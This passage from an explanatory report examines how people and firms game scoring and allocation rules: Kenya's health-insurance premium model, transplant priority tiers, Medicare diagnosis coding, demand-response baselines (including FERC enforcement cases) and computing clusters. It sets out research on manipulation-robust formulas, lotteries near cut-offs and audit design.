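In the same example, owning a radio adds 1,234 shillings to the prediction and owning a phone adds 2,970. If the family denied owning a radio or a phone, its premium would fall by about 116 shillings to 393, which is still more than the correct premium of just under 303. Hiding the radio and phone is gaming by definition, but here it would bring the premium closer to what the law intended. A richer family whose income was underestimated could hide the same things and move its premium further from the correct amount.

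Gaming in Kenya would also not produce the kind of bunching found in Colombia and Georgia. The premium rises gradually with predicted income, so getting just below any particular income level saves people little, except near the minimum charge and the line below which they pay nothing. To measure gaming, researchers would have to compare people's answers with what is in their homes.

Officials say that gaming happens. Harry Kimtai, then principal secretary for health, said in early 2025 that "some Kenyans have found a way to manipulate it", according to Nation's *Only 3.5 million salaried Kenyans carry SHA’s financial burden*. Former health minister Deborah Barasa told MPs the same, according to *Health insurance reforms echo NHIF failures, add new burdens* (Kahenda, 2025). Neither report gives the number of people involved. *Poverty is a social issue not a mathematical problem* (2026) reports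 that people involved in Kenyan health policy expect both manipulation and the exclusion of poor households. The reconstructed model cannot show whether gaming happens, because it uses survey answers from before the premiums existed.

SHA has tried to rely less on what people report about themselves. In February 2025 it told The Star that it had linked its systems to outside sources, including the registrar of companies and mobile phone data (*SHA to snoop on mobile money, KRA records*, 2025). It expected a new algorithm to raise the average informal-sector premium from 560 shillings to 880. By August the average contribution from members without a salary was 591 shillings, according to Kahenda. People with low premiums may be more likely to pay them, so the average premium assessed could have risen by more than the average paid. Such links can reveal a hidden company, but there is no official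 record of whether a household has a radio or a covered toilet.

SHA also says it will refine the tool as more people register. Registration gives it millions of answers about things like roofs and radios, but it doesn't measure what households consume, and the model has to be trained on consumption data. SHA would have to run a new survey to get that data, and people who know that the answers affect premiums may hide assets in the survey, as Indonesians did.

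### Unpaid premiums

Most Kenyan members who should pay a premium do not, so unpaid premiums affect SHA's budget far more than hidden radios do. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a guide to the new system by the fact-checkers Africa Check, reports that 33.7 million people, including children and other dependants, had registered by November 2026. In March, SHA had 16.8 million principal members, 12.6 million of them in the informal sector, and 4.78 million active contributors.

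Salaried workers made up 77% of contributors in August 2025. If the share was the same in March 2026, about 1.1 million informal workers were paying, or 9% of registered informal workers. Some of the others owed nothing, because in early 2025 SHA had classed about 1.5 million people as too poor to pay.

Avoiding a charge that one could pay is evasion. Failing to pay a charge that one cannot afford has the same effect on SHA's accounts, but it is not a way of getting something outside the rules. Evidence from Kenya supports both explanations:

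- **Inability to pay.** A health volunteer in a poor part of Nairobi told Africa Uncensored that the system charges most of the people she registers 650 shillings a month. For families below the poverty line, that can be a tenth of their income or more. Peris Nduta, who used to wash clothes for a living, broke her leg and could not work. Friends helped her make a first payment, but she could not keep it up.
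- **Evasion.** Kimtai complained of people who register, pay, get treatment and then stop paying. The economist X. N. Iraki likewise says that many Kenyans pay only when they are ill. Someone who does this gets the benefit of insurance without sharing the cost in healthy years.

Employers deduct salaried workers' contributions, so those payments are not evidence that Kenyans with money are willing to pay. Under the old insurer, informal workers could join for a flat 500 shillings a month, but few did. The model did not exist then, so its errors cannot be the whole reason for non-payment now. Many of those workers may also have been too poor to pay the flat fee.

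Some people may also think the insurance is not worth having. Kahenda reports that Nairobi patients had trouble getting outpatient care that SHA was supposed to cover, and that SHA owed private and faith-based hospitals 33 billion shillings. A family that contributes every month and then has to pay the clinic too has little reason to keep contributing.

SHA could test these explanations with its own records. If people wait until they are ill to pay, payments should cluster just before hospital visits at every level of premium. If premiums are too high, payment should rise when SHA lowers the charge for a randomly chosen group of poor households. Flexible instalments would help people with irregular incomes, and allAfrica reported that SHA included them in a door-to-door registration and compliance drive that began on 16 November. Stricter enforcement would be a poor test because it would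 take money both from evaders and from people choosing between insurance and food.

### Heart pumps and transplant priority

Doctors can alter a patient's score by changing the treatment. In 2018 the US transplant system, which ranks heart patients without AI, revised its urgency tiers for donor hearts and moved patients with a balloon pump up to the second-highest tier (O'Connell, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The pump sits inside the main artery and helps a failing heart move blood. Doctors decide whether a patient needs one, so a transplant centre could improve a patient's place in the queue by inserting one.

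The share of heart transplant recipients who were on a balloon pump before surgery rose from 7.0% to 24.9%. Part of that rise would have happened even if no doctor had changed a decision, because the new rule gives patients on pumps hearts sooner, which raises their share of recipients. Among patients joining the waiting list, balloon-pump use rose much less, from 6.1% to 9.7%. That figure leaves out pumps inserted after listing, which are the easiest way to move a patient who is already waiting into a higher tier.

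Comparing hospitals gives stronger evidence that the rule changed treatment. CTSNet's *Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* summarises a study of patients whose hearts were too weak to supply the body with enough blood. At transplant centres, the share who received mechanical support rose from 25% to 43% after the rule changed. The share stayed the same at other hospitals, where doctors could not use the devices to move patients up the transplant list. New medical evidence in favour of the devices would probably have affected both groups of hospitals, although specialist centres may adopt new methods sooner.

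Even so, the extra pumps were not necessarily a result of gaming. Some patients may have needed one all along, and the new rule may have led centres to provide it. Doctors could also use temporary pumps instead of the surgically implanted ones that used to keep many patients alive during a long wait. According to SRTR, the US transplant registry, the number of candidates on life support with an implanted pump in the left side of the heart fell by 324 between 2017 and 2019, while the use of balloon pumps grew. A patient who can expect a heart within weeks may do better with a temporary device than with an extra operation.

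A pump can therefore be sound treatment for one patient and a way to move up the list for another. A balloon pump also carries risks and can keep a patient in hospital, which makes it a more burdensome way to gain priority than hiding a radio. But the patient bears most of these burdens, while the centre decides whether to use the pump. If centres insert pumps in patients who could manage without them, the tier will contain a wider mix of patients and will be a less reliable guide to who is in most danger.

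### Diagnosis codes in Medicare Advantage

The US government pays Medicare Advantage insurers a fixed sum for each member and raises it for members whose records list costly conditions. Without that adjustment, insurers would lose money on sick people and try to avoid them. But it also means that each additional diagnosis on a member's record can bring the insurer more money, whether or not the member gets any extra care.

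Insurers can profit from this even if every diagnosis is true. The government sets the payments using the records of traditional Medicare, where doctors have less reason to write down every condition. Suppose 20 in every 100 people have a certain illness and cost 12,000 a year each to treat, while the other 80 cost 8,000 each. Doctors in traditional Medicare record the illness in only half of those who have it. The 90 people without a recorded diagnosis include 10 who are ill, so the average cost across the 90 is 8,444. The government will therefore pay 12,000 for a member with the diagnosis and 8,444 for one without.

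An insurer with the same mix of 100 members looks harder for cases and records all 20. It receives 915,556, but treating its members costs 880,000, so the government overpays by 4%. An audit that checked each diagnosis against the patient's health would find no errors.

McConnell and Millán-Quijano class this kind of coding as manipulation by an intermediary, like that of the Colombian officials. The economists Michael Geruso and Timothy Layton, whose work they cite, estimated in 2020 that Medicare Advantage members had risk scores 6% to 16% higher than the same people would have had in traditional Medicare. The government deducts a fixed percentage from all the insurers' scores to allow for this, which works like raising the cut-off from 60 to 70. An insurer loses money if it records diagnoses no more thoroughly than traditional Medicare, so it too has a reason to look harder for them.

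Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes reduces the work of keeping thorough records. Some products also suggest billing codes, and American doctors can charge more for a visit when the notes show more complex work. In the earlier example, a claimant could afford to add ten points at 30 each. If software cut the cost to 3 each, the same claimant could add a hundred, and the score would no longer distinguish between claimants.

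Bills may rise after a clinic adopts such software because its doctors are now paid for work they used to leave out of the notes, or because the software lists conditions the doctor mentioned but did not treat. Comparing the notes with a recording of the visit would help show which is happening, but it would not remove the overpayment in the Medicare example, where the extra diagnoses were all correct. To remove that, the government would have to recalculate how much it pays for each diagnosis, using equally thorough records.

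## Scoring rules and audits that allow for manipulation

Strategic classification treats altered data as a design problem. The allocator publishes a rule, claimants alter their data in response, and the allocator judges the rule by its errors on the altered data. A formula that fits the old records closely, like Medicare's payment formula, can still perform poorly on the altered ones.

In an invented example, an agency pays 10 for each day of work that a claimant reports having lost. Exaggerating gets harder the further a claimant goes, so adding *a* false days costs the claimant 2.5*a*². The claimant does best by adding two days, and the agency overpays by 20. If the agency pays 5 a day instead, the claimant adds one day and the agency overpays by 5. Halving the rate cuts the overpayment to a quarter because the claimant adds half as many false days and each one earns half as much. But a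 claimant who really lost four more days than a neighbour now gets only 20 more instead of 40.

If everybody exaggerated by two days, the agency could keep the higher rate and deduct 20 from every payment. This fails when some people exaggerate more than others. Suppose half the claimants find exaggeration four times as difficult, so they add only half a day and gain 5. Deducting the average gain of 12.5 leaves them 7.5 short and the other claimants 7.5 ahead. Lowering the rate narrows that gap, which a flat deduction cannot do.

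### Lower weights, dropped traits and retraining

An allocator can give less weight to data that are easy to alter, drop such data, or refit the formula after claimants respond. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, compared the first and third methods in a simulation of 10,000 people and three kinds of behaviour. The behaviour that predicted best was also the easiest to alter, and half the people could alter their behaviour ten times as easily as the rest.

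| Formula | Weights on the three behaviours | Squared error on its training data | Squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.01, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,198 |
| Retrained once | −0.02, 2.84, −2.34 | 1.90 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 3.01, 0.09, 0.10 | 0.25 | 4,215 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 3.54, −0.52, 0.70 | 0.32 | 8,401 |
| Designed for manipulation | 0.29, 0.50, −0.01 | 7.27 | 6.86 |

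Retraining a scoring formula can produce a cycle. When a formula rewards a behaviour, people inflate it, so it stops predicting anything and the next formula ignores it. People then have no reason to inflate it, so it predicts well again and the formula after that rewards it again. Each formula performs very well on the data used to train it. In other cases retraining settles on a stable formula, and pooling data from several rounds can dampen the swings, but the allocator may make many bad decisions in the meantime.

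Dropping the easily altered data ends the cycle but loses information. In the phone records that Björkegren and colleagues collected in Kenya, a phone's average battery level was among the better predictors of its owner's characteristics, but it was also easy to alter. When they excluded such measures, the formula sometimes had no useful data left. Lowering the weights on these measures instead keeps some of the information, but the allocator has to know how easily people can alter each one.

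### A test with real phones

Björkegren and colleagues measured those costs in a field experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Their app recorded how people used their phones, as the apps of digital lenders do. Financial rules prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people based on what its formula predicted about them.

For some weeks the app offered randomly chosen rewards for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. Participants' responses showed that sending texts was easier to change than making calls, and that simple counts were easier to change than measures such as how much texting varied from day to day. Gaming was about twice as easy for a participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability as for one at the 10th.

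The app then offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that the user was, for example, a high earner. Some people faced a standard machine-learning formula, while others faced one adjusted to account for manipulation. For income, the standard formula deducted 0.395 cents for every text sent. The adjusted formula cut that to 0.107 cents and placed some weight on evening texts, which were harder to change. Some participants saw the formula and a calculator showing what each behaviour would earn, while others learned only what the app was trying to guess.

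Across all the characteristics tested, the standard formula's typical error was $3.78 when it was secret and $4.64 when people could see it, a rise of 23%. The adjusted formula's error was $4.13 when people could see it, 9.3% above that of the secret standard formula, so the adjustment removed more than half of the added error. When both formulas were public, the adjusted formula's error was 11% lower, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.021). For income alone the gap was 5%, which could easily be chance.

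An early version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), put the loss from openness at 23% and about 8%, so the main result has held up through revision. After the experiment, the researchers found that the cost estimates they had been using were not the best fit. They calculated that the typical formula people had faced still delivered 90% of the available improvement.

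Later work examined cheaper ways to apply the method. The online appendix to Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, shows that observing each person only once gives nearly the same cost estimates. The researchers also asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. A formula based on those guesses would have achieved about four-fifths of the predicted improvement for income, but none for a test of reasoning.

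The experiment shows that the method can work on real people who are trying to beat it, but it is weaker evidence that the method would work for rationing. Participants earned money for seeming rich or clever, whereas a benefit programme rewards people for seeming poor, often with far more at stake. The phone data were also poor predictors to begin with, explaining about 3% of the variation in income.

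### Adjusting a formula already in use

Few public agencies can rebuild a payment formula from scratch. In *Strategic Feature Selection*, Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026) studied two adjustments that officials do make: dropping items and applying ridge regularisation, a common statistical technique that shrinks all the remaining weights towards zero.

Medicare makes adjustments of this kind to the regression formula that turns diagnoses into insurers' payments. Its 2024 changes removed malnutrition and angina from the formula and gave diabetes with complications the same weight as diabetes without them, so recording the complications does not raise an insurer's payment. Kaur and colleagues cite a projection that intensive coding would cost the government $40 billion in 2025.

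They find that ranking items by how easily insurers can inflate them, and dropping the worst, is generally a mistake. Shrinking applies a single setting to every weight. If the remaining items are about equally easy to inflate, one setting suits them all. Even very manipulable items can then stay if they predict costs well. If some items are much easier to inflate than others, dropping items becomes more attractive, because any one setting is too harsh for some and too lenient for others. An item is also worth dropping when a less manipulable one carries nearly the same information. Officials therefore need to choose the items and the amount of shrinking together.

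Kaur and colleagues tested their method on 5,000 simulated Medicare patients, raising the rates of certain diagnoses to match the inflation found in earlier research. The method kept 25 of the 30 conditions in the data, including all of those that a rival proposal would have removed as too intensively coded. Its error after manipulation was about 40% lower than when they kept every condition and used only shrinking, and it also beat the rival proposal. The simulation assumes that officials know how easily insurers can inflate each diagnosis, and that insurers respond only once, whereas real insurers would keep looking for profitable ways to respond.

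### A lottery near the cut-off

A sharp cut-off gives people just below it the strongest reason to cheat. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) derives the best rule for an allocator that wants to give the good to the most deserving but also to limit what claimants spend on inflating their scores. When there are enough places for a sizeable share of applicants, as with public housing or food subsidies, that rule is to choose partly by chance among those near the cut-off.

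In the earlier example, the benefit is worth 300, each extra point on the score costs 30 to fake, and the agency wants to help everyone whose true score is at least 60. The agency could give the benefit to nobody below 55 and everybody above 65, and raise the chance of getting it by 10 percentage points for each point in between. An extra point would then be worth 30 on average, the same as it costs to fake, so nobody would gain by faking.

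The lottery mistakenly passes over 125 people with scores between 60 and 65 in favour of 125 with scores between 55 and 60, but the two groups are on average only about three points apart. Raising the cut-off to 70 would have served the right people, but 1,000 genuine claimants would have spent a total of 150,000 on inflating their scores. The lottery also works when some people find faking harder than others, because a slope gentle enough to discourage those who can fake most easily also discourages everyone else.

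Li and Qiu find that if everyone faces the same cost per faked point, leaving a little gaming in place is never the best policy. Over each range of scores, the allocator should either remove the incentive to fake or rank people strictly and accept what they spend on faking. Much cheaper faking would make the lottery useless, since at 3 a point the band would have to stretch from 0 to 100. An allocator who can divide the good can get the same result without a lottery by making the benefit rise gradually with the score.

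### When the good can harm the person who gets it

A need score measures how badly off someone is, but some programmes select people by how much they would benefit. The two can differ because a medical treatment or a loan can leave some recipients worse off. Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, gives the example of a subsidised programme that helps people build a credit record. An applicant can improve their record by joining someone else's credit card account, without becoming a better candidate for the programme.

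Without gaming, the best rule is to admit everyone whose predicted benefit is zero or more. If everyone can raise their apparent benefit by the same amount, say 0.35, the agency can set the published cut-off at 0.35 and still admit the right people. Suppose a second group, with better connections, can add 0.90. A cut-off of 0.90 keeps out everyone whom the programme would harm, but it also excludes people in the first group who would gain up to 0.55. A cut-off of 0.35 admits the right people from the first group, but it also admits people from the second who are expected to lose up to 0.55.

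The best cut-off depends on the agency's objective. An agency that must avoid harm needs 0.90. If predicted benefits are spread evenly around the cut-offs, total benefit is greatest at the midpoint of 0.625 when the groups are equally large, and at 0.46 when the well-connected make up only a fifth of applicants. An agency that wants to limit the worst loss to either group may choose another number. Separate cut-offs would solve the problem, but only if the agency could identify the groups and the law allowed it to treat them differently.

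Gaming does not always reduce the total benefit in this model. If the published cut-off is too strict, the programme would help some of the people who get in by altering their records.

### How often to audit

All these rules take the cost of altering data as given, and an audit raises it. Suppose a lie brings a claimant *g* if nobody checks. The allocator audits with probability *p*, and a claimant whom it catches loses the benefit and pays a fine *F*. On average the lie brings

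(1 − p)g − pF

which is zero or less when

p ≥ g/(g + F).

To deter false claims for a benefit of 300, the allocator has to audit one claim in three if the fine is 600, but only one in ten if it is 2,700. Georgian families considering whether to ask for a second interview also had to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss.

Here *p* is really the chance of detecting a lie. If inspectors miss 40% of lies, the allocator must audit 56% of claims instead of a third. The condition also has to hold for each claimant separately. If a predictive model sends inspectors only to people who look suspicious, everyone else is free to lie, and they may work out that they won't be audited.

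*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) also accounts for the cost of lying. If hiding an asset costs 90, the lie brings only 210, and a fine of 600 then requires audits of 23% of claims to deter it. The paper also allows applicants to qualify honestly. In one of its examples, put on the same scale as above, an applicant can earn a real credential for 180 or file a false statement of assets for 60, with a fine of 300 if caught. If the allocator audits 5% of statements, lying costs 90 on average, so the applicant lies. If it audits 40%, lying costs 300 on average, so the applicant earns the credential.

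Whether claimants will game a piece of data depends partly on how the allocator checks it. An allocator that can verify a useful but easily faked item doesn't need to drop it or give it less weight. In a programme for poor people, though, claimants who can't fake their data may still be able to qualify by actually becoming poorer.

Anagnostides and colleagues recommend random audits for heart transplants, with a penalty if a board decides that a patient did not need the device that raised their priority. They warn that badly designed audits could have side effects, such as making doctors hesitate to use a pump in a borderline case.

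### Wrong findings and fines that nobody can pay

The audit condition ignores inspectors' mistakes, which makes a huge fine with very few audits look like the cheapest policy. Suppose 9,000 honest people claim the benefit of 300, and inspectors wrongly find against 2% of those they audit.

| | Fine of 600, one in three audited | Fine of 2,700, one in ten audited |
|---|---|---|
| Honest people audited | 3,000 | 900 |
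| Wrong findings | 60 | 18 |
| Loss to each person, including the benefit | 900 | 3,000 |
| Total loss | 54,000 | 54,000 |

The two policies deter liars equally and take the same total from innocent people. But losing 3,000 is likely to hurt a poor household much more than 3.3 times as badly as losing 900, so the smaller fine does less harm. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that a decision-maker who does not bear the harm of false accusations will prefer severe penalties and little checking, while one who counts that harm will prefer lighter penalties and more checking. They also find that auditing more than is needed to stop the lying makes things worse. Auditing all the claimants in the first column would deter nobody else and triple the wrong findings to 180.

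Large fines also fail when claimants can't pay them. If a family can pay only 100, the effective fine is 100 whatever the law allows, and the allocator must audit three claims in four to deter false ones, or every claim if the family can pay nothing. The allocator can collect the fine by deducting it from later benefits, but this takes money from the people the programme exists to help.

Fear of a wrong finding can keep honest people from applying. At the audit rates in the table, honest claimants still gain on average. But a family without the right papers might expect inspectors to get its case wrong half the time. Under the larger fine, it would face a one in 20 chance of losing 3,000, and it may not be willing to take that risk for 300. If the allocator audited everyone and kept the fine at 2,700, any honest family that put the chance of a wrong finding above one in ten would expect to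 lose money by claiming. Asking for missing papers before imposing a penalty would reduce this risk without helping liars much.

### Whether to publish the rule

Secrecy looks like a cheaper defence than audits. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* makes the case for secrecy by arguing that the more clearly people know how their behaviour affects a decision, the more easily they can manipulate it. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* (2021) likewise treats gaming as a consequence of openness. The Kenyan phone experiment supports both papers. When participants could see the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, though many were too small to distinguish from chance. When they could not see it, 39% were in that direction.

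The lawyers Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that disclosure makes gaming easier only in limited circumstances. They say regulators should not take a decision-maker's warnings about gaming at face value, because the decision-maker may be hiding bias or poor work. An allocator can publish its error rates, overall and by group, without helping anyone cheat. If those rates look bad, the allocator should have to justify them or disclose more, perhaps to a regulator first.

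Kenya's health authority, for example, could have published how often its premium model overcharged the poorest households, instead of leaving reporters to work it out. Families could not have learned from that figure whether hiding a radio would lower their premiums.

Secrecy can also make an allocator's data worse. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, modelled people who cannot see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones. People who cannot qualify leave their data alone when the rule is published, but when it is hidden, some guess wrongly and alter their data anyway, which makes it harder for the allocator to learn who truly qualifies. In the worst case, the allocator's mistakes rise by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much people still rely on older rules, so a γ of 0.9 means ten times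 as many. This worst case is not a forecast, and it matters mainly for rules that keep changing, because people have time to learn a good rule if the allocator keeps it.

Secret rules do not always stay secret. Björkegren and colleagues recount a press report of a swindler who studied a digital lender's decisions for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day. Insiders can also exploit a formula that is kept from the public, as happened in Colombia.

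The two sides are partly arguing about different information. Publishing the exact weight that a formula gives to owning a radio helps a family that wants to hide one, and the case for withholding weights is strongest when an item is easy to alter, counts for a lot and is hard to verify. But a formula that relies on such items is fragile even if its weights are secret, and in Kenya redesigning the formula removed more than half of the loss from openness. Telling claimants what the allocator has recorded about them, by contrast, lets them correct wrong entries, and the allocator can check any correction that would change the result.

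## Rations based on past use and the ratchet effect

Claimants may also change their behaviour long before any decision, if they expect the allocator to use that behaviour to set their next ration or target. Soviet planners, working without AI, raised a factory's target after it beat the old one. The economist Joseph Berliner interviewed Soviet emigrants about factory life in the 1930s and 1940s for his book *Factory and Manager in the USSR*. He found that managers kept plant capacity, workers and materials in reserve. A manager who could produce 120 tonnes against a target of 100 might stop at 102, collect the bonus and keep next year's target within reach.

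Economists use the term "ratchet effect" when people hold back now because good performance or low use would worsen their terms later. Managers also found ways to delay higher targets. According to the reference entry *Ratchet Effect*, a factory's target did not rise to reflect new equipment until a state committee had certified it, and by then the manager usually had another investment project under way. Bhaskar, in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, notes that the ratchet effect also occurs in capitalist firms.

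### What an extra tonne is worth

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, worked out how much the ratchet weakens a bonus. Suppose a manager earns a bonus *b* for each tonne above the target, and the planner adds a share λ of any excess to the next year's target. If the interest rate is *r*, an extra tonne is worth only

b × r/(r + λ)

to the manager. Take a bonus of 60, a λ of 0.5 and an interest rate of 0.1. The extra tonne earns 60 now, but it raises next year's target by half a tonne, which costs the manager 30. If output then returns to its usual level, the target drifts back down, costing 15 the year after, then 7.50 and so on. These losses add up to 60, so the manager eventually pays back the whole bonus and gains only from having had the money early. At 10% interest the losses are worth 50 today. That leaves 10, or one sixth of the bonus, and the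 manager will not make the extra tonne if the effort costs more than that.

*The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, by Bain, Miller and colleagues, re-examined the usual conclusion about hidden capacity for managers who receive a fixed bonus for reaching the target. The bonus complicates that conclusion. A manager who can only just reach the target has a strong reason to produce as much as possible, but one who can reach it easily still has little reason to go much further.

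The planner could remove the ratchet by promising never to use this year's output against the manager, but that promise is hard to believe, like the ministry's promise never to pay for a half-built hospital wing. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) starts from the fact that a firm usually knows more about its capacity than the planner does, so its output is valuable information. Laffont and Tirole (1988) observe that whoever has discretion in an organisation can use what others reveal.

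Competition can reduce the ratchet effect. In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) found substantial ratchet effects in a laboratory labour market, which nearly disappeared when they introduced competition. A worker whose employer raises the quota can move to another employer, but someone who depends on a single public insurer or benefits office usually has no alternative.

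### Payments for using less electricity

Demand response schemes pay electricity customers to cut their use when power is scarce. Nobody can observe what a customer would have used otherwise, so the scheme estimates this baseline from recent use. The baseline works like a ration that the customer can sell back, and customers can enlarge it by using more on ordinary days. The schemes described here calculate baselines with fixed formulas, not AI.

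Suppose a scheme pays customers 1.00 for each unit of electricity they use below their baseline during an event. The baseline is their average use over the last ten ordinary days, and electricity costs 0.20 a unit. Using one extra unit on each of those days costs 2.00 and raises the baseline by one unit, which earns an extra 1.00 per event. The customer breaks even after two events and profits from the third. Schemes usually leave event days out of the average, so the same inflated baseline can apply to several events in quick succession.

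The same arithmetic penalises households for saving energy. A household that already switches its heater off during events might also use one unit less on ordinary days. Over ten days this takes 2.00 off its bill, but the household loses 1.00 at every event that draws on those days. After three such events, it is 1.00 worse off than if it had not cut back.

Many schemes make it cheaper to inflate a baseline by averaging only the days of highest use. *Analysis and Evaluation of Baseline Manipulation in Demand Response Programs* (Wang and Tang, 2020) lists the weekday rules of three US grid operators. The table applies the invented prices to a customer whose use would otherwise be the same every day.

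| Days that set the baseline | Cost of raising it by one unit | Events needed for a profit |
|---|---|---|
| Highest 4 of the last 5 (PJM, eastern US) | 0.80 | 1 |
| Highest 5 of the last 10 (New York) | 1.00 | 2 |
| All of the last 10 (California) | 2.00 | 3 |

Wang and Tang proved that a customer who maximises its own gain will use at least as much as normal on ordinary days and no more than normal on event days. A customer whose baseline has fallen too low will not cut its use during an event, because the first units it saves only bring it down to the baseline and earn nothing. They found the same manipulation in simulations, and they cited a stadium that turned on all its lights in the daytime to raise its baseline.

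### Factories that inflated their baselines

The best-documented real cases come from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which polices US wholesale power markets. In the three settlements below, the companies agreed to the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

The Rumford paper mill in Maine normally generated almost all its own electricity. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), a consultant advised the mill to cut back its generator and buy power from the grid during the five days in 2007 that set its baseline for grid use. The mill spent $120,000 on this power, then returned to normal and offered to reduce its grid use every working day at the minimum price. The grid operator nearly always accepted, and because days with accepted offers did not count towards the baseline, the baseline barely changed for six months.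 Rumford received $2.8 million without ever reducing its use. FERC described the same scheme at another mill, Lincoln Paper.

Big River Steel, in Arkansas, used a different loophole. Its grid operator, MISO, which covers much of the central United States, estimated a customer's normal use by averaging its highest days in the past 45, leaving out any day with an accepted offer. If that left no days, MISO used the five highest of all 45. From 2019 the mill offered a one-megawatt reduction every day, so every day had an accepted offer (FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2023)). Suppose a mill uses 300 megawatts on half its days and 200 on the rest. Its five highest days average 300, so it appears to save 100 megawatts on each 200-megawatt day by running as usual. Big River gave back $15.9 million. MISO's staff may have encouraged some of its offers, since a 2016 presentation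 suggested that planned shutdowns could qualify for payment.

The gas producer Linde planned its whole production schedule around the 45-day rule. It ran its Indiana plant hard for about a week without offering reductions, then at a lower level for about 41 days, collecting payments for the difference. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) reports that from 2020 Linde also ran some machines only to raise its electricity use and released the gases they produced into the air. Linde gave back $48.5 million and paid a $10.5 million penalty. At the prices in the household example, using one extra unit on each of seven days would cost 1.40 and earn 38 over the 38 days that Linde calculated the effect of a week's spike would last.

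Leaving out event days had shrunk the 45-day window to seven days, which made baselines easier to inflate than they looked. Counting event days would not solve the problem, because customers who really cut their use on those days would lower their own baselines.

In late 2025 FERC accepted MISO's plan to make customers prove, by actually cutting their use, that they can deliver the reductions they have registered, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts MISO's Revised Demand Resource Real Power Testing Requirements* (2025). RTO Insider, a trade publication, describes the plan as an effort to deflect fraud. Tests expose customers that cannot cut their use, but Linde could probably have passed one and then gone back to its schedule. GridLab's *CA Flex BluePrint* (2026) lists inaccurate or gameable baselines among four recurring flaws in California's programmes.

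In April 2026 FERC also fined American Efficient $722 million and ordered it to repay about $410 million for an energy-efficiency project that did not reduce energy use. That case, too, depended on what customers would have used otherwise, though not on a baseline set from their past use.

### Households in Anaheim and Britain

Households have less to gain than steel mills from inflating their baselines, and the evidence that they do so is weaker. *Residential Customer Response to Real-time Pricing* (Wolak, 2007) analysed a trial of 123 households in Anaheim, California, in which the utility paid households to use less electricity in peak hours on certain days in summer 2005. Households in the scheme used 12% less than the control group in those hours, but the utility paid for almost seven times the reduction estimated by comparison with the control group.

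Much of the measured reduction came from the paid households using more on ordinary days, as the theory of baseline inflation predicts. But Wolak found no significant difference in use on the day before or after an event, and he describes the sevenfold overpayment as evidence that the baseline was too generous. A generous baseline leads to overpayment even when nobody tries to inflate it. Wang and Tang cite a case study in which a utility would have paid out at least half its revenue in rebates just because its baselines were inaccurate.

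Britain's Demand Flexibility Service, launched in winter 2022/23, gave households a cheaper way to inflate their baselines. The baseline was their average use at the same time on the previous ten ordinary weekdays, adjusted for their use in the three hours before the event. Utility Week, a trade magazine, found people on online forums who had raised their payments from a few pounds to tens of pounds by using more power in those three hours. One claimed a profit of £175 per event. If the adjustment adds the full increase to the baseline, an extra unit in each of the three hours costs 0.60 at the invented prices and earns 1.00 straight away.

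The grid operator, now called NESO, dropped the adjustment for the second winter. Utility Week reported that forum users had already considered inflating the ten-day average instead, and that one concluded ten days of extra use "might outweigh the returns". This is the same calculation as in the ten-day example, and the result would be different if events were frequent.

The size of the payment would matter too. NESO's *Nearly 2 million households and businesses registered for Demand Flexibility Service* gives a cost of £11.9 million for 3,759 megawatt-hours in winter 2023/24, or about £3.17 a kilowatt-hour. The next winter it was £1.2 million for 3,918 megawatt-hours, or 31 pence a kilowatt-hour. If customers received all of that money and paid 25 pence a kilowatt-hour for electricity, the payment from one event would have covered ten days of extra use in 2023/24, but it would have taken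 nine events in 2024/25. NESO also called 44 events in 2024/25, up from 16, so customers with inflated baselines had more chances to be paid.

Forum posts show that the trick worked, but not how many people used it. The Centre for Net Zero, a research group founded by the supplier Octopus Energy, found that gaming had no measurable effect on the total reduction, according to Utility Week. It did find that the official method overstated the savings, because it counted households that used more during an event as having saved nothing, instead of subtracting their extra use from the total.

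### Faked work on computing clusters

Companies that share computers among many teams face a similar problem. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) describes a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could guarantee to keep them busy. Users added loops to their programs that occupied the processors without doing anything useful. The allocation rule was an ordinary administrative one that did not involve AI.

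Suppose a team needs 100 machines at the end of each month but only 40 on a normal day, and the company requires teams to use 80% of the machines they hold. The team can give up machines it will need later, or it can run empty loops on 40 of them. If it runs the loops, the company will record 80 busy machines and may buy more hardware to meet demand that does not exist.

Ghodsi and colleagues proposed a rule that depends on current requests instead of past use. It gives users equal shares of the resource each needs most, relative to the total available. Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of Ann's tasks needs one processor and four gigabytes, and each of Ben's needs three processors and one gigabyte. Under the rule, Ann runs three tasks, which take two thirds of the memory, and Ben runs two, which take two thirds of the processors. Neither can run more tasks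 by overstating what a task needs, so the rule is strategy-proof. But like the uniform rule for steel, it assumes users gain nothing from holding more than they need now.

### How retraining creates a ratchet

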